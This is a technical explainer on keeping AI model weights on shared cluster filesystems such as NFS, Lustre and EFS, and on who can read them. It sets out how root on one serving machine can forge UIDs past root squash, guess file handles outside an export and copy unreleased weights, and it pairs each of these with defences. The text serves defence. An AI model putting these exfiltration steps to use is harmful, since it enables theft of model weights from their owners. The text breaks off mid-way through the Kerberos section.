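# Shared cluster filesystems as a broad read path to model weights

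## Why serving fleets keep model weights on a shared filesystem

A shared cluster filesystem is a directory tree on storage servers that many computers use over a network, almost as if it were on their own disks. Research computing centres have run such systems for decades. Companies that serve large AI models now also use them to store model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies those files can run the model, so it matters who can read them, and that is harder to determine on a shared filesystem than on a single computer.

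### Weights as files

A model's size on disk is roughly its number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the bytes per parameter. One trillion parameters take 1 TB (10¹² bytes) at one byte each, 2 TB at two bytes, and 0.5 TB at four bits.

Released models are close to the sizes this arithmetic predicts. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, takes 16.38 GB, according to Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026). Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.7-Code has one trillion parameters and stores most of its weights in four bits each. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* gives its size as 554 GiB (about 595 GB), and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* lists 64 numbered weight files, most of them 9.81 GB. The later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026), and its original files total 1,453.8 GiB, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3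 GGUF* (2026).

Model weights are stored in ordinary files that any standard tool can copy. Many open models use the safetensors format, which, as *DeepServe* (2025) explains, keeps the numbers in contiguous blocks that a program can map directly into memory.

### From mount to first answer

A serving machine is a computer, usually with GPUs, that loads model weights and answers requests. It is a client of the storage system, and the directory tree it uses is called the share. The machine first mounts the share, which means attaching it at a local path such as `/models`. Programs can then open files under `/models` the same way they open local files.

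Then the serving engine starts. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the startup of vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, into six stages, all of which must finish before the first answer can go out. The process starts and imports its libraries; the engine initialises; the weights load; a compiler turns the model into GPU code; a trial run measures how much GPU memory is left for requests in progress; and the engine records its GPU operations for quick replay.

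The engine uses the share when it loads a model. It opens each weight file, which requires its user to have read permission, and reads the contents over the network. The data first enter the page cache, where the operating system keeps recently read file contents in main memory, then move to the program's own buffers and from there to GPU memory. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU training cluster, traced this route on an NFS share.

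After that, the engine does not read the files from disk again until the next start, according to Red Hat, which sells a serving platform built on vLLM. A serving machine therefore needs its weight files for only minutes at a time, but the mount and its read access normally remain for as long as the machine or its container runs.

### Users, groups and root

Unix systems know each user by a number, the UID, and each group of users by another, the GID. Every file carries the UID of its owner, one GID, and a set of rights known as POSIX permissions. A listing of one weight file might look like this:

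```
-rw-r-----  1  modelsvc  serving  9810000000  Nov 12 09:14  model-00001-of-00064.safetensors
```

The opening dash marks an ordinary file. The next three characters show that the owner, `modelsvc`, can read (`r`) and write (`w`) the file but not execute it. Members of the group `serving` can only read it, and the last three dashes mean that everyone else has no access. Administrators also write these permissions as 0640. The last three digits are for the owner, group and others, and each is the sum of 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. Directories use the same notation for permissions. The University of Manchester's *Directory Permissions and File Sharing* annotates such a line for users of the university's computing cluster, where only the owner can access a home directory by default.

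When a program opens a file, the system compares the program's UID and GID with the file's. If the UIDs match, the owner's rights apply. If only the GIDs match, the group's rights apply, and if neither matches, the rights set for others apply. Root, the administrator account with UID 0, is exempt from these checks on its own machine, so it can read any local file. It can also run a program under any other UID.

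On a shared filesystem, the storage server also takes part in deciding whether to allow access, but it has only the client's message to identify the person or program behind a request. Under AUTH_SYS, the common NFS authentication method, the server accepts the UID and GIDs in that message without verifying them.

### NFS, Lustre and caching layers

The Network File System (NFS) dates from the 1980s and is the simplest of the systems in use. A server exports a directory to a list of clients, which send it requests to look up, read and write files. Linux has long included both the client and the server. The server may be a single computer or a storage appliance with many disks and network ports behind one address. Researchers at Meta's FAIR laboratory ran three clusters of more than 8,000 GPUs each on a mixture of NFS products and Lustre. Kumar, Prativadi and colleagues (2026) report in *PRISM*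 that NFS was sufficient for their AI research, although it lacks some POSIX guarantees.

Lustre comes from supercomputing. Its metadata servers store file names, permissions and locations, while its storage targets hold the contents. A large file can be striped across many targets, so one client can read from all of them at once. On a small Azure filesystem with four targets, NVIDIA read a weight file at about 2.0 GB/s when it was stored on one target and 6.4 GB/s when it was striped across all four. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, Lustre was faster at writing large checkpoints, but an NFS appliance was up to 80 times faster on metadata operations with 256 clients. Lustre's nodemap feature can also sort clients into named groups with different rules.

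A caching layer, by contrast, holds copies of files stored elsewhere, often in a cloud object store that may be in another region. Software such as Alluxio keeps these copies near the serving machines and presents them as a directory, commonly through FUSE, the Linux mechanism that lets an ordinary program provide a filesystem. NetEase Games, a Chinese games company, uses a tool called Fluid to manage Alluxio in such a setup, which it described on the website of CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes project. The serving engine can read the directory like any other mounted volume, although whose permissions the caching layer checks is a separate question.

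### What sharing saves

Suppose a fleet has 1,200 serving machines and 12 models of about 1 TB each, and each machine serves one model at a time. Storing all the models on one shared filesystem takes about 12 TB. If each machine instead kept its own copy of the model it serves, the fleet would store about 1.2 PB. If each machine kept all 12 models so that it was ready to serve any of them, the fleet would store about 14.4 PB.

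Avoiding repeated downloads matters more than saving storage. According to Red Hat, downloading a model with over a trillion parameters takes about an hour and a half on a gigabit internet connection. With a shared filesystem, the fleet downloads the model once, and a replacement for a failed machine mounts the same volume and starts reading. NetEase Games also reports in its account for CNCF that when each team cached the same base model separately, the copies wasted memory and the versions became hard to manage.

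Serving fleets probably keep weights on a shared filesystem mainly so that they can add machines fast enough to follow traffic, which they can't do if each addition takes an hour. Faster loading also saves money, the benefit vendors like to cite. DigitalOcean engineer Brett Snyder says that moving 720 GB takes nine to ten minutes over a 10 Gbps link and two to three minutes from the company's 40 Gbps NFS product. These times assume the full link speed, so real transfers will often take longer. At his price of $27.52 an hour for eight H200 GPUs, he calculates that ten slow starts a day waste up to $1,377 a month, about 7% of the rent.

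Security is another argument for keeping a single copy, since twelve directories are easier to monitor than 1,200 local disks. Red Hat describes a process in which an organisation approves a model once, stores it once, and records its location in a registry.

### Measured load times

Published timings differ on how much reading the weights adds to start-up time, and most of the difference seems to come from where the files were stored. Kim and colleagues started vLLM on a server that had not served the model before, with the weights on a local NVMe disk. Start-up took 57 to 85 seconds for models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and loading accounted for only 5–11% of that time. For one 7-billion-parameter model, loading took 6.9 of the 74.3 seconds and compilation took 24.4. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) reports a similar share, 7–10%, on an array of four fast solid-state disks. Total start-up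 time grows with model size. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports around 50 seconds for models below 10 billion parameters, 160 near 70 billion and 300 above 400 billion.

With an empty page cache, Verma's startup of Qwen3-8B took 201.2 seconds from a shared network filesystem and 138.5 seconds from local block storage, which was itself slow. With the file already in the page cache, both took about 11 seconds. The raw read test in the same study ran at 34.7 MB/s from the share. Reading the 16.38 GB at that rate would have taken nearly eight minutes, so the engine must have read faster than the test did. The study used one machine and an evidently slow share, so the exact ratio is weak evidence.

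The only detailed case for a very large model is NVIDIA's account of its own system. NVIDIA loaded the 554 GiB of Kimi-K2.7-Code from Azure's managed Lustre service onto 16 H100 GPUs in two machines. The first attempt took 4,575 seconds, about 76 minutes. After engineers striped the files across all four storage targets and switched to a loader that reads large blocks in parallel, loading took 318 seconds. NetEase Games, also describing its own system, reports a comparable drop for models of around 70 billion parameters: 42 minutes when reading directly from storage in another region, 14 minutes with an Alluxio cache, and 3 minutes once Fluid fetched the files ahead of time.

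A shared filesystem can lose its speed advantage when many nodes read from it at once. *ExaServe* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. When 256 nodes each read the small Llama-3-8B model from the shared Lustre filesystem, their requests overloaded the metadata server and added more than 600 seconds to startup. Staging took about 50 seconds when one node read the files and broadcast them to the other nodes' memory.

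A local disk that already holds the model is thus the fastest source, and the share is useful when a machine does not have the model yet. Some operators use both. AWS's *Preloading models to high speed local storage to accelerate LLM startup* describes a team that published a model to a Lustre share and had each machine copy it to its local disk, 32 copy operations at a time, before serving. Every machine in that design must still read from the share, whereas Aurora's broadcast needs only one reader.

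### One volume, many containers

Many fleets run on Kubernetes, which places containers (packaged programs with their own view of the filesystem) on machines in small units called pods. *Model Caching*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its serving framework Dynamo, describes the usual way to give pods access to weights. The operator creates a storage volume in ReadWriteMany mode, which lets many pods mount it at once. A one-time job downloads the model to the volume, and every worker pod then mounts the volume and reads the weights from it. NVIDIA states that all current Dynamo recipes follow this pattern.

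In the example, workers mount the entire volume, with the directories of different models side by side under one root, and the manifest does not mark the mount read-only. Both details matter for security. Kubernetes can mount just a subdirectory and can make the mount read-only, but some operators are likely to copy the example unchanged.

NVIDIA's *Choose Kubernetes storage for model weights, compilation artifacts, and shared caches*, which covers Dynamo 1.6.1, advises fast shared storage for large models that start on several machines. NVIDIA's *Model Storage Overview* points Azure customers to managed Lustre and Amazon customers to EFS, a managed NFS service. For large clusters, however, NVIDIA prefers that a new worker copy the weights from a running worker's GPU memory, with storage as the fallback. Leading AI companies publish little about how they store the weights they serve, so the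 evidence for shared storage comes mainly from vendors' instructions and research clusters.

### Why permissions end up coarse

The operator of the hypothetical fleet could use Unix permissions to keep its 12 models apart, by creating 12 groups and 12 service accounts and setting every file's mode to 0640. Nebius, a cloud company, shows its customers how to set up a team's directory on a shared filesystem in roughly this way. Several ordinary pressures discourage operators from doing this.

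If any machine may have to serve any model, the simplest arrangement is a single service account that can read them all. Software defaults encourage this arrangement. NVIDIA's *Caching NIM Models*, the guide to a tool that stores packaged models on a cluster, gives user 1000 and group 2000 as the defaults for the pods that download models, regardless of the model. Operators can change both numbers, but the product works without the change.

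Another reason is that users can share one cache directory. Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, provides a download library that stores everything it fetches under one root directory. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs one such directory for all users of its research cluster so that they don't need separate copies, as its *Storage* explains. In AMD's *Model Caching*, a serving engine uses a shared cache by default, with the option of a dedicated, isolated one.

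File permissions have loosened too. Hugging Face's library used to set downloaded files to 0600, so only the owner could read them. A user with a company-wide cache complained, in Lightrun's copy of the issue *Permission on local cached files should be configurable*, that colleagues could not read what one of them had already downloaded. The developers then changed the library. According to Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, it now creates a scratch file in the cache and copies that file's permissions to the weights. On a typical Linux system these are 0644, which lets every user read the weights. NVIDIA's *Configuration* goes further for a cache on the host machine, with an optional command that gives every user read, write and execute rights on the whole directory.

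These practices are reasonable for the models in these examples, because outsiders can download them anyway and hiding them from a colleague would protect little. Kumar and colleagues make the same distinction for training data at Meta, with low barriers for open data in research and strict access control for sensitive data in production. The problem arises when a company puts unreleased weights on a share that it set up by following instructions meant for open models.

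Suppose the invented fleet used one service account and one cache directory, with files that every user can read. Each of the 1,200 machines needs one model but has a mounted path to 12. An intruder with root on one machine can always take the model that machine is serving, since those weights are in its memory. Whether the intruder can also take the other 11 depends on how the storage system controls access, so the central design question for the share is what root on one client can read.

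## How an NFS server decides who may read a file

Before an NFS server returns any part of a weight file, it checks the client's address against a list and the requesting user against the file's permissions. *Securing NFS* describes both checks for an older release of Red Hat's Linux system, and current Linux servers still make them. The client supplies the user's ID numbers for the permission check, so root on one client can often read far more than that machine needs.

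### The export list

The administrator of a Linux NFS server lists the directories to share in the file `/etc/exports`, along with the clients that may mount each one. For the invented fleet of 1,200 machines and 12 models, one line might be enough:

```
/srv/models   10.20.0.0/21(ro,root_squash)
```

This line exports `/srv/models` to every address in one block of the internal network. The option `ro` makes the export read-only, and `root_squash` removes the special powers of a client's root user. Both are defaults, according to the Linux manual page *exports(5)*. An entry can also name a single machine, a pattern of host names, or, with an asterisk, every client. Each entry has its own options, and an entry for a single machine takes precedence over one for a network.

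The list identifies machines only by address or name. A client sends no username or password when it mounts the share, as Red Hat points out, so any machine with a listed address gets in. The block in the example has 2,048 addresses, 848 more than the fleet needs. A test machine given one of the spare addresses could mount all 12 models. If the list uses host names, access also depends on DNS, the system that translates names into addresses, and an attacker who controls the DNS server can point a listed name at a different machine. In *Security for the NFSv4 Protocols*, a draft revision of the security rules for NFS version 4, Noveck (2026) also considers checks on the source address easy to defeat.

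By default, a Linux server also requires AUTH_SYS requests to come from a network port numbered below 1024. Unix systems traditionally reserve those ports for root, so the rule stops an ordinary user on a client from forging requests with a false UID, but it doesn't stop someone with root access. A read-only export prevents an intruder from altering or deleting the weights, but not from stealing them, because copying a file only requires reading it.

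### One read request

When the serving engine opens a file under `/models`, the client's operating system sends the server a series of requests. Each one carries a credential. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *System Authentication*, which reproduces part of an older internet standard, gives the five fields of an AUTH_SYS credential. For a service account in the fleet they might hold:

```
stamp          48213          (an arbitrary number)
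machine name   serve-0417
UID            2001
GID            3001
further GIDs   3002, 3003     (up to 16)
```

The machine name has almost no effect on the server's decision. Myklebust and Lever explain in *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default* that servers typically ignore the name, which need not match the sender's real host name or even stay the same from one request to the next. The server therefore relies on the UID and the GIDs.

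According to the software company Micro Focus, the server compares these numbers with the file's permissions in the same order as a local system: owner, then group, then everyone else. Any GID in the request can match the file's group. A file with owner 2001, group 3001 and mode 0640 is readable with the credential above because the UID matches the owner.

Under NFS version 3, the server repeats this check on every read because it keeps no record of which files a client has open. It therefore has to depart from local rules in two ways. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Permission issues* reproduces the section of the version 3 specification that explains them. On a local disk, a program can keep using an open file after someone has tightened its permissions. To imitate this, the server should let a file's owner use it regardless of its mode. The server also can't distinguish between a client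 running a program and a client reading it, so it treats execute permission as read permission. Under these rules, the owner's UID can read a weight file even if its mode is 0000, and carelessly setting the mode to 0751 lets every user read the file, although the last digit grants only execute permission.

The limit of 16 further groups gives operators another reason to use one broad group. If each model has its own group, a service account that reads 12 models can list all its groups in a single request, but one that reads 18 cannot.

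### Numbers that nobody verifies

On a single computer, the operating system sets a program's UID, and the program can't change it without root privileges. An NFS server that uses AUTH_SYS lacks this protection, because the client's operating system supplies the UID and nothing verifies it.

The document by Myklebust and Lever is an internet standard from 2022, better known as RFC 9289, which adds encryption to the message protocol beneath NFS. Its Appendix A lists four weaknesses of AUTH_SYS:

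1. AUTH_SYS protects neither the secrecy nor the integrity of requests, user numbers and file contents. Someone who can watch the network can copy the weights as they pass, unless another layer encrypts the traffic.
2. It does not authenticate the client machine. The request contains only the unprotected name.
3. No authority signs or otherwise verifies the UIDs and GIDs. The server and all its clients must also agree on which user or group each number stands for.
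4. Because nothing protects the numbers from alteration, the server can't prove afterwards who made a request. A log entry for UID 2001 records only what the request contained.

When root on a client runs a program as another user, the client sends that user's UID as usual, and the server does not verify it. Red Hat's *File Permissions* states that anyone logged in as root on a client can therefore switch user and reach any file on the share.

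Unverified UIDs also cause accidents. Red Hat warns that two people with the same UID on different machines can modify each other's files. NVIDIA's model-storage tool makes such a clash more likely because it defaults to UID 1000, which many Linux systems assign to their first ordinary user.

### What root squash changes

Under the NFS version 3 specification, a Unix server by default treats UID 0 (root) as an unprivileged user, which Linux administrators call root squash. Without this default, anyone who can become root on a client could read all remote files.

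The code that does it is short. In version 6.19.8 of the Linux kernel, which Debian's *auth.c* shows, root squash has these effects:

- UID 0 becomes the anonymous UID, which is 65534 unless the administrator chooses another.
- GID 0 becomes the anonymous GID, also 65534 by default, whether it is the main group or one of the further groups.
- All other UIDs and GIDs stay as they are.

If the resulting UID is still 0, because squashing is off, the server handles the request with privileges that override file permissions. For any other UID, it drops those privileges and applies the permissions normally.

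According to the Linux manual page, root squash does not apply to other UIDs and GIDs that may be just as sensitive. On a weights share, the sensitive ID is the service account's. Root squash fully protects a file only if it belongs to UID 0 and group 0 and gives everyone else no rights. No serving engine could read such a file over AUTH_SYS either, so this arrangement suits only models that are stored and not being served.

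A less obvious gap is that squashed root can keep access through a group. If a request carries UID 0 and lists group 3001 among its additional groups, the server replaces the UID but keeps the group, so the requester can still read a file that group 3001 may read. Micro Focus places squashed root under "everyone else", which is correct only when none of the remaining groups matches. Server products differ, and some refuse UID 0 altogether.

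Some operators turn root squash off. This was originally done for diskless clients, which keep even their operating system on the NFS server and need root access to run it. In a serving fleet, a more likely reason is a download job that runs as root and has to write to the share. Red Hat advises against disabling root squash unless it is unavoidable. An operator who must disable it can limit the exception to the machine that runs the job by giving that machine its own export entry.

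### A weight file that belongs to UID 2001

The table shows how the Linux server's rules apply to a weight file with owner 2001 and group 3001 when an intruder has root on a client that the export list allows. Its last row uses `all_squash`, an option that replaces every UID and GID with the anonymous ones.

| Server setting | File mode | Request states | Server uses | Rights that apply | Can root read it? |
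|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squash off | 0640 | UID 0, GID 0 | UID 0, GID 0 | Root's exemption | Yes |
| Root squash on | 0640 | UID 0, GID 0 | UID 65534, GID 65534 | Everyone else: none | No |
| Root squash on | 0644 | UID 0, GID 0 | UID 65534, GID 65534 | Everyone else: read | Yes |
| Root squash on or off | 0640 | UID 2001, GID 3001 | UID 2001, GID 3001 | Owner: read | Yes |
| Root squash on | 0640 | UID 0, further GID 3001 | UID 65534, further GID 3001 | Group: read | Yes |
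| `all_squash` on | 0640 | UID 2001, GID 3001 | UID 65534, GID 65534 | Everyone else: none | No |

With mode 0640, root squash blocks a read request from UID 0, but an intruder who sends that request can still read the file by claiming UID 2001 instead. Root squash is therefore useful mainly against accidents, such as a maintenance script that runs as root and accesses the share by mistake. With mode 0644, which Hugging Face's download library typically produces, root squash has no effect on reading.

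A restrictive parent directory can block reads of a 0644 file, because a client normally has to look the file up by its path before reading it. This is weaker protection than a strict mode on the file itself, because after the lookup the client refers to the file by an identifier, and a Linux server with default settings no longer checks the directories above it. Operators should restrict both the directory and the file.

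Mode 0640 does stop an intruder who has only an ordinary account on the client, say with UID 1500. The client's operating system puts 1500 in the request, and the port rule blocks any request the intruder constructs himself. The server finds that 1500 matches neither the file's owner nor its group, and refuses the read. File permissions therefore separate users on a client only as long as no intruder controls root.

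### When root on one client can read everything

Root on one client can read every model on the share if the client is allowed to mount a directory that contains all the models, the server accepts AUTH_SYS, and the server uses whatever non-zero UID the client sends. The one-line export for the invented fleet meets all three conditions. It accepts AUTH_SYS because that is the Linux default.

Root squash and file modes do not stop someone with root on a client from reading the weights, because that person can send a request with the owner's UID, which passes both checks. Splitting the models among 12 service accounts with mode 0640 would not help, since root can act as any of them. Unusual UIDs would not help either, because an ordinary directory listing shows them. Separate accounts still help protect against intruders without root, and some of the stronger arrangements require them.

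The claim is false when one of the conditions isn't met. For example, an operator can export each model only to the machines that serve it, so that root on a machine can access only that machine's models. But then a machine can't switch to another model until someone changes the export list. The models should also be on separate filesystems, because a client can sometimes access files outside an exported subdirectory on the same filesystem.

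Another way is to have the server choose the UID. `all_squash` normally turns every user into user 65534, but an administrator can set a different number for each client:

```
/srv/models   10.20.0.17(ro,all_squash,anonuid=2001,anongid=3001)
/srv/models   10.20.0.18(ro,all_squash,anonuid=2002,anongid=3002)
```

The server now treats every request from 10.20.0.17 as coming from user 2001, whatever IDs the machine sends, and every request from its neighbour as coming from user 2002. If each model has its own owner and group and mode 0640, root on either machine can read only one model. The Linux manual page has a similar entry for one person's home directory on a PC. Red Hat objects that mapping everyone to a common user defeats the original purpose of an NFS share. That is a fair objection where many people keep their own files on the share, but a serving machine that runs one service account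 loses very little.

This arrangement still depends on addresses, so an intruder who takes over a neighbouring machine's address can read that machine's model. It also needs an entry for each machine, so operators with 1,200 machines would have to generate the file automatically. It is still a large improvement for a few words of configuration, provided that operators can assign models to machines in advance.

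The server can also stop accepting AUTH_SYS and require proof of the user's identity, usually through Kerberos, a login system in which a central server issues encrypted tickets. Root on a client can then act only as the users whose tickets or keys are on that client.

### The case for AUTH_SYS

Operators can reasonably stay with AUTH_SYS in a small, closed network where the same few people administer every machine, because only someone who already has access to everything could send a false UID. Noveck accepts AUTH_SYS on networks with enough trust that every machine could have the same root password, and says many practices he advises against elsewhere are unobjectionable there.

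Another reason is that the established alternative requires administrators to supply cryptographic keys to every client, including short-lived ones, which Myklebust and Lever call expensive at scale. A serving fleet that adds and removes machines as traffic changes has many short-lived clients. Myklebust and Lever also describe a problem particular to clouds, where a provider may want to control the machines and leave user accounts to its customers, but the established alternative generally manages machine and user identities together.

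AUTH_SYS is also fast, since the server only compares a few integers. The older scheme's encryption uses a separate key for each user, which makes it impractical to offload to dedicated hardware on a large system, and according to Myklebust and Lever no such hardware has come to market. When each machine in a fleet reads a terabyte at startup, slower reads leave GPUs idle. But a server can authenticate users without encrypting traffic, and the speed concern applies mostly to encryption, so it is a poor reason to leave users unauthenticated.

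The argument from closed networks is the most important one for model weights, but it doesn't fit a large serving fleet well. A firewall keeps strangers' machines away from the storage server. The danger here is that an intruder takes over a legitimate serving machine, and serving machines process outside input all day. Trusting the network means trusting all 1,200 of them. Noveck argues more generally that the assumption of trusted access usually fails in organisations of significant size.

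### The 2026 draft on NFSv4 security

Noveck, who works at the storage company NetApp, wants the NFSv4 standards to change. The existing specifications describe AUTH_SYS as "OPTIONAL". He thinks implementers took this to mean they could use AUTH_SYS without harm, and the specifications contained no threat analysis that might have corrected them. He concedes in his draft, as he did in the March version, that "a mistake was made".

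The draft says that clients should not use AUTH_SYS unless the connection itself provides protection, including proof of the client machine's identity. It does not ban the practice outright, because the working group is reluctant to make software written to the old rules noncompliant. One passage of the threat analysis does forbid servers to accept AUTH_SYS from unauthenticated clients, so the wording is evidently not settled. The draft also advises servers not to give any remote user unrestricted access, because an intruder who gained root on one client could compromise the server and affect all its other clients. Root squash exists for the same reason.

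The text is a work in progress by one author, Noveck, who marks many passages as still needing agreement from the NFS group at the IETF, the internet standards body. Version 15, dated 24 June 2026, expires on 26 December 2026 unless someone renews it. In August 2026 the group's document list, *Network File System Version 4 (nfsv4)*, still showed version 15 as the latest and listed it as a related draft, which the group had not adopted. In *Security Needs for the NFSv4 Protocols* (2021), Noveck and Lever, who is also an author of RFC 9289, had already called the NFSv4 approach to security inadequate.

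Authenticating the machine would stop an impostor using a listed address, but Noveck acknowledges that it would not stop an intruder with root on the real machine. He writes that excluding root "probably isn't sufficient in most environments" and would rather have servers limit each client to a group of users or a single user. Linux servers can already limit each client to a single user through `all_squash` with a separate UID for each client.

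## Stronger access control for NFS and its limits

Under AUTH_SYS, an intruder with root on one serving machine can claim to be almost any user, so file permissions alone do not protect the other models on the share. An operator can limit what each machine can mount, have the server assign the user, or require cryptographic proof of identity. These measures help most when each machine has its own identity and needs only one model. They also depend on the server's code, in which an AI model found two serious flaws in 2026.

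### Read-only exports

With the `ro` export option, an NFS server refuses any request that would change the filesystem, whatever UID the request contains. A read-only mount is weaker because the client's operating system enforces it, so root on that client can undo it. With a read-only export, clients can't modify the files even if a Kubernetes manifest leaves the mount writable, as NVIDIA's example does.

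Tampering with a shared file has a wide effect. An intruder who overwrote one weight file would change the model on every machine that loaded it afterwards. But somebody has to publish new models, so at least one machine needs write access:

```
/srv/models   10.20.0.0/21(ro)   10.20.8.5(rw)
```

The 1,200 serving machines can only read, while a publishing machine at 10.20.8.5 can also write. Under AUTH_SYS, that machine's address is its only proof of identity. According to the current manual for the exports file, which Arch Linux distributes, rights can differ by authentication method, so one export can accept AUTH_SYS for reading and require Kerberos for writing.

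To limit copying as well, the operator has to control which files a machine can reach or which users it can act as.

### One export per model

Suppose the operator gives each of the 12 models its own directory and export, and lists only the 100 or so machines that serve it:

```
/srv/models/model-01   10.20.0.0/25(ro)
/srv/models/model-02   10.20.0.128/25(ro)
```

If an intruder on a machine in the first block tries to mount `model-02`, the server refuses, because the machine's address isn't on that list. But a client can sometimes reach a file without mounting the directory that contains it.

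After a client looks up a file, it uses a file handle instead of the path to identify it. The handle is a short string of bytes that the server supplies and the client includes in every read request. *Making Filesystems Exportable*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains why a name is not enough. A local program can keep a reference to a file through the operating system, but a remote client needs one that still works after someone renames the file or restarts the server.

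When a handle arrives, the server can easily check that the file is on an exported disk filesystem, meaning one formatted volume. Checking that the file is also inside the exported directory, which is called subtree checking, is harder because the server has to walk up through the parent directories. Subtree checking has been off by default since version 1.1.0 of nfs-utils, the Linux package that manages exports, because the developers decided that it "tends to cause more problems than it is worth". With subtree checking on, the handle has to include information about the file's location, so a client can lose access to an open file when someone renames it. The kernel documentation adds that the check takes a lot of work and that some filesystems can't support it properly.

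With the check off, a client that presents a valid handle can read a file outside its export, as long as the file's own permissions allow it. In *kNFSD Signed Filehandles*, Coddington (2026), of the storage company Hammerspace, warns that handles are easy to guess because they follow a regular format. He found the unknown part of a handle in about 20 hours in a simple local test. He estimates that it would take around a day over a real network, a delay that might well not deter an intruder who wants an unreleased model.

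The security company HvS-Consulting built the attack into its testing tools. It works if the server runs Linux with subtree checking off, the export is a subdirectory that the attacker can mount, and the filesystem numbers its top directory predictably, as many common ones do. The effect varies by filesystem. Both btrfs and ZFS can divide a pool of disks into parts, which btrfs calls subvolumes and ZFS calls datasets, and only the ZFS parts form a boundary:

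| Filesystem on the server | What a client could reach outside its export | What separates two models |
|---|---|---|
| ext4, XFS | Other files on the same filesystem | A filesystem for each model |
| btrfs | All subvolumes and snapshots, even unmounted ones | A btrfs filesystem for each model |
| ZFS | Other files in the same dataset | A dataset for each model |

The ZFS result comes from an internal trial. HvS-Consulting did not add ZFS to its tools, because the attack needed a lot of guessing and the storage appliances the company examined had secure default settings.

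The server's own files can be at risk too. HvS-Consulting describes a fresh Debian machine that exports `/srv` from the same filesystem as the operating system. Root owns the file of hashed user passwords, but the file's group ID is 42, which root squash does not change. A client can therefore read the file and try to crack the passwords. Red Hat's systems avoid this exposure because they set the file's group ID to 0.

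The recommended fix is to export only whole filesystems. For the invented fleet, this means 12 volumes or 12 ZFS datasets, one per model, each exported from its top directory to the machines that serve that model. An intruder with root on one machine can then read one model instead of 12. Separate ext4 or XFS volumes waste some space because they can't share free space with each other.

The `crossmnt` option can undo the separation. If the operator sets it on the parent directory `/srv/models`, the server also exports every filesystem mounted below that directory, with the parent's options, unless the operator has listed that filesystem separately. An operator who adds such an entry for a monitoring machine, for convenience, could give that machine access to all 12 models.

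Operators who can't split the disks can turn on subtree checking instead. The manual suggests it for filesystems that are mostly read-only, see few renames and have exported subdirectories, which fairly describes a weights share. Administrators should be careful with older instructions, because a 2024 copy of the Linux manual page recommends `no_subtree_check`, the option that disables the check, as the only protection against guessed handles. Tekeser-Glasz's *exports(5): update and correct information about subdirectory exports* fixed the mistake and added a warning that a malicious user can sometimes reach other filesystems by replacing the exported directory with a symbolic link. A read-only export should prevent that, since replacing a directory requires write access.

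Linux 7.1 added another defence, signed handles. Lever submitted Coddington's work on them in April in *NFSD changes for the v7.1 merge window* (2026), and Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, merged it. With the new `sign_fh` option, the server computes an eight-byte code from each handle and a secret key, then appends the code to the handle. A client that alters or invents a handle can't compute the right code, so the server rejects the request. A guessed code has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of being right.

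Signing is off by default, as Coddington explains in *NFSD*, the published form of the change. The administrator has to supply a key and then keep using it. Replacing the key invalidates every handle that clients hold, and the old and new keys never work at the same time. Enabling signing on a live export also invalidates existing handles, so the operator should plan to remount the share across the fleet. Signed handles are also longer, and on some filesystems they exceed the 64-byte limit of NFS version 3.

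The server checks file permissions no matter how a client obtained the file handle, so `all_squash`, which lets the server choose the UID, is a useful second barrier. If the server treats every request from a machine as UID 2001, an intruder on that machine who guesses the handle of a file with owner 2002 and mode 0640 still can't read it.

### EFS access points

Amazon's managed NFS service, EFS, offers similar controls through access points, which AWS's *Working with access points* describes as application-specific entry points to a shared filesystem. An access point can set the user, the starting directory, or both on the server side.

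According to AWS's *Enforcing a user identity using an access point*, the user setting makes EFS replace the client's UID and GIDs with the access point's for every operation. If the access point has UID 2001, EFS checks permissions for 2001 even when root on a client claims UID 2002. An operator can get the same result on a plain Linux server, but only with an entry for each address. The EFS setting belongs to the access point, so a hundred machines can use it and a replacement machine needs no new entry.

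The directory setting makes one directory, such as `/model-01`, look like the top of the filesystem. AWS's *Enforcing a root directory with an access point* states that EFS then behaves like a Linux server with subtree checking off, meaning it does not check that a file handle belongs to a file inside that directory. EFS makes its handles unpredictable, so guessing one should fail. But a client that obtained a handle another way, such as through a second access point, can use it to read and write the file.

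EFS enforces file permissions inside and outside the starting directory, so the operator should set the user as well as the directory. The hypothetical fleet would need 12 access points, each with its own UID, and files that only their owner can read. AWS mentions 755 as a common mode for the starting directory, but that mode lets every user list the directory's contents, so 750 is a better choice for unreleased weights.

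EFS uses IAM, AWS's permission system, to decide which clients may use which access point. Under IAM, a machine acts in a role with stated rights. AWS's *Using IAM to control access to file systems* lists three rights for NFS clients: read-only access, write access, and root access. A policy can grant these rights through a single access point, as the example in AWS's *Using access points in IAM policies* does for each application's role. A fleet could have one role per model, with read-only access through that model's access point.

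The operator has to turn these controls on, because the default policy on a new EFS filesystem does not use IAM and gives full access to any client that can connect over the network. This is how SAP ended up with open EFS shares. Firewall rules can't restrict a machine to a particular access point, because AWS applies them to the filesystem's network address, which all the access points share.

AWS allows an action if either the filesystem's policy or the client role's own policy permits it. A careful filesystem policy can therefore still leave all 12 models open if someone has given the serving role a broad right to mount any EFS filesystem. An explicit denial in the filesystem's policy blocks that access, because in IAM a denial overrides any permission.

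An intruder with root on a serving machine can use that machine's role, so EFS limits the theft to one model only if the role has access to only one model. If all 1,200 machines share a role so that any of them can serve any model, the intruder can mount all 12 access points.

### Kerberos

Kerberos replaces the unverified numbers in an AUTH_SYS request with proof that the requester holds a secret key. NFS uses it through a security layer named RPCSEC_GSS. Suppose a serving engine runs under the account `model01`:

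1. The machine proves to a central Kerberos server that it has the account's key. No person is present to type a password, so the key is normally in a file on the machine, known as a keytab. The Kerberos server returns a login ticket that lasts some hours, and the machine stores it in a cache.
2. When the engine opens a weight file, a helper program sends the login ticket to the Kerberos server and receives a service ticket for the NFS server. The service ticket contains the account's name and a temporary key, encrypted so that only the NFS server can read them.
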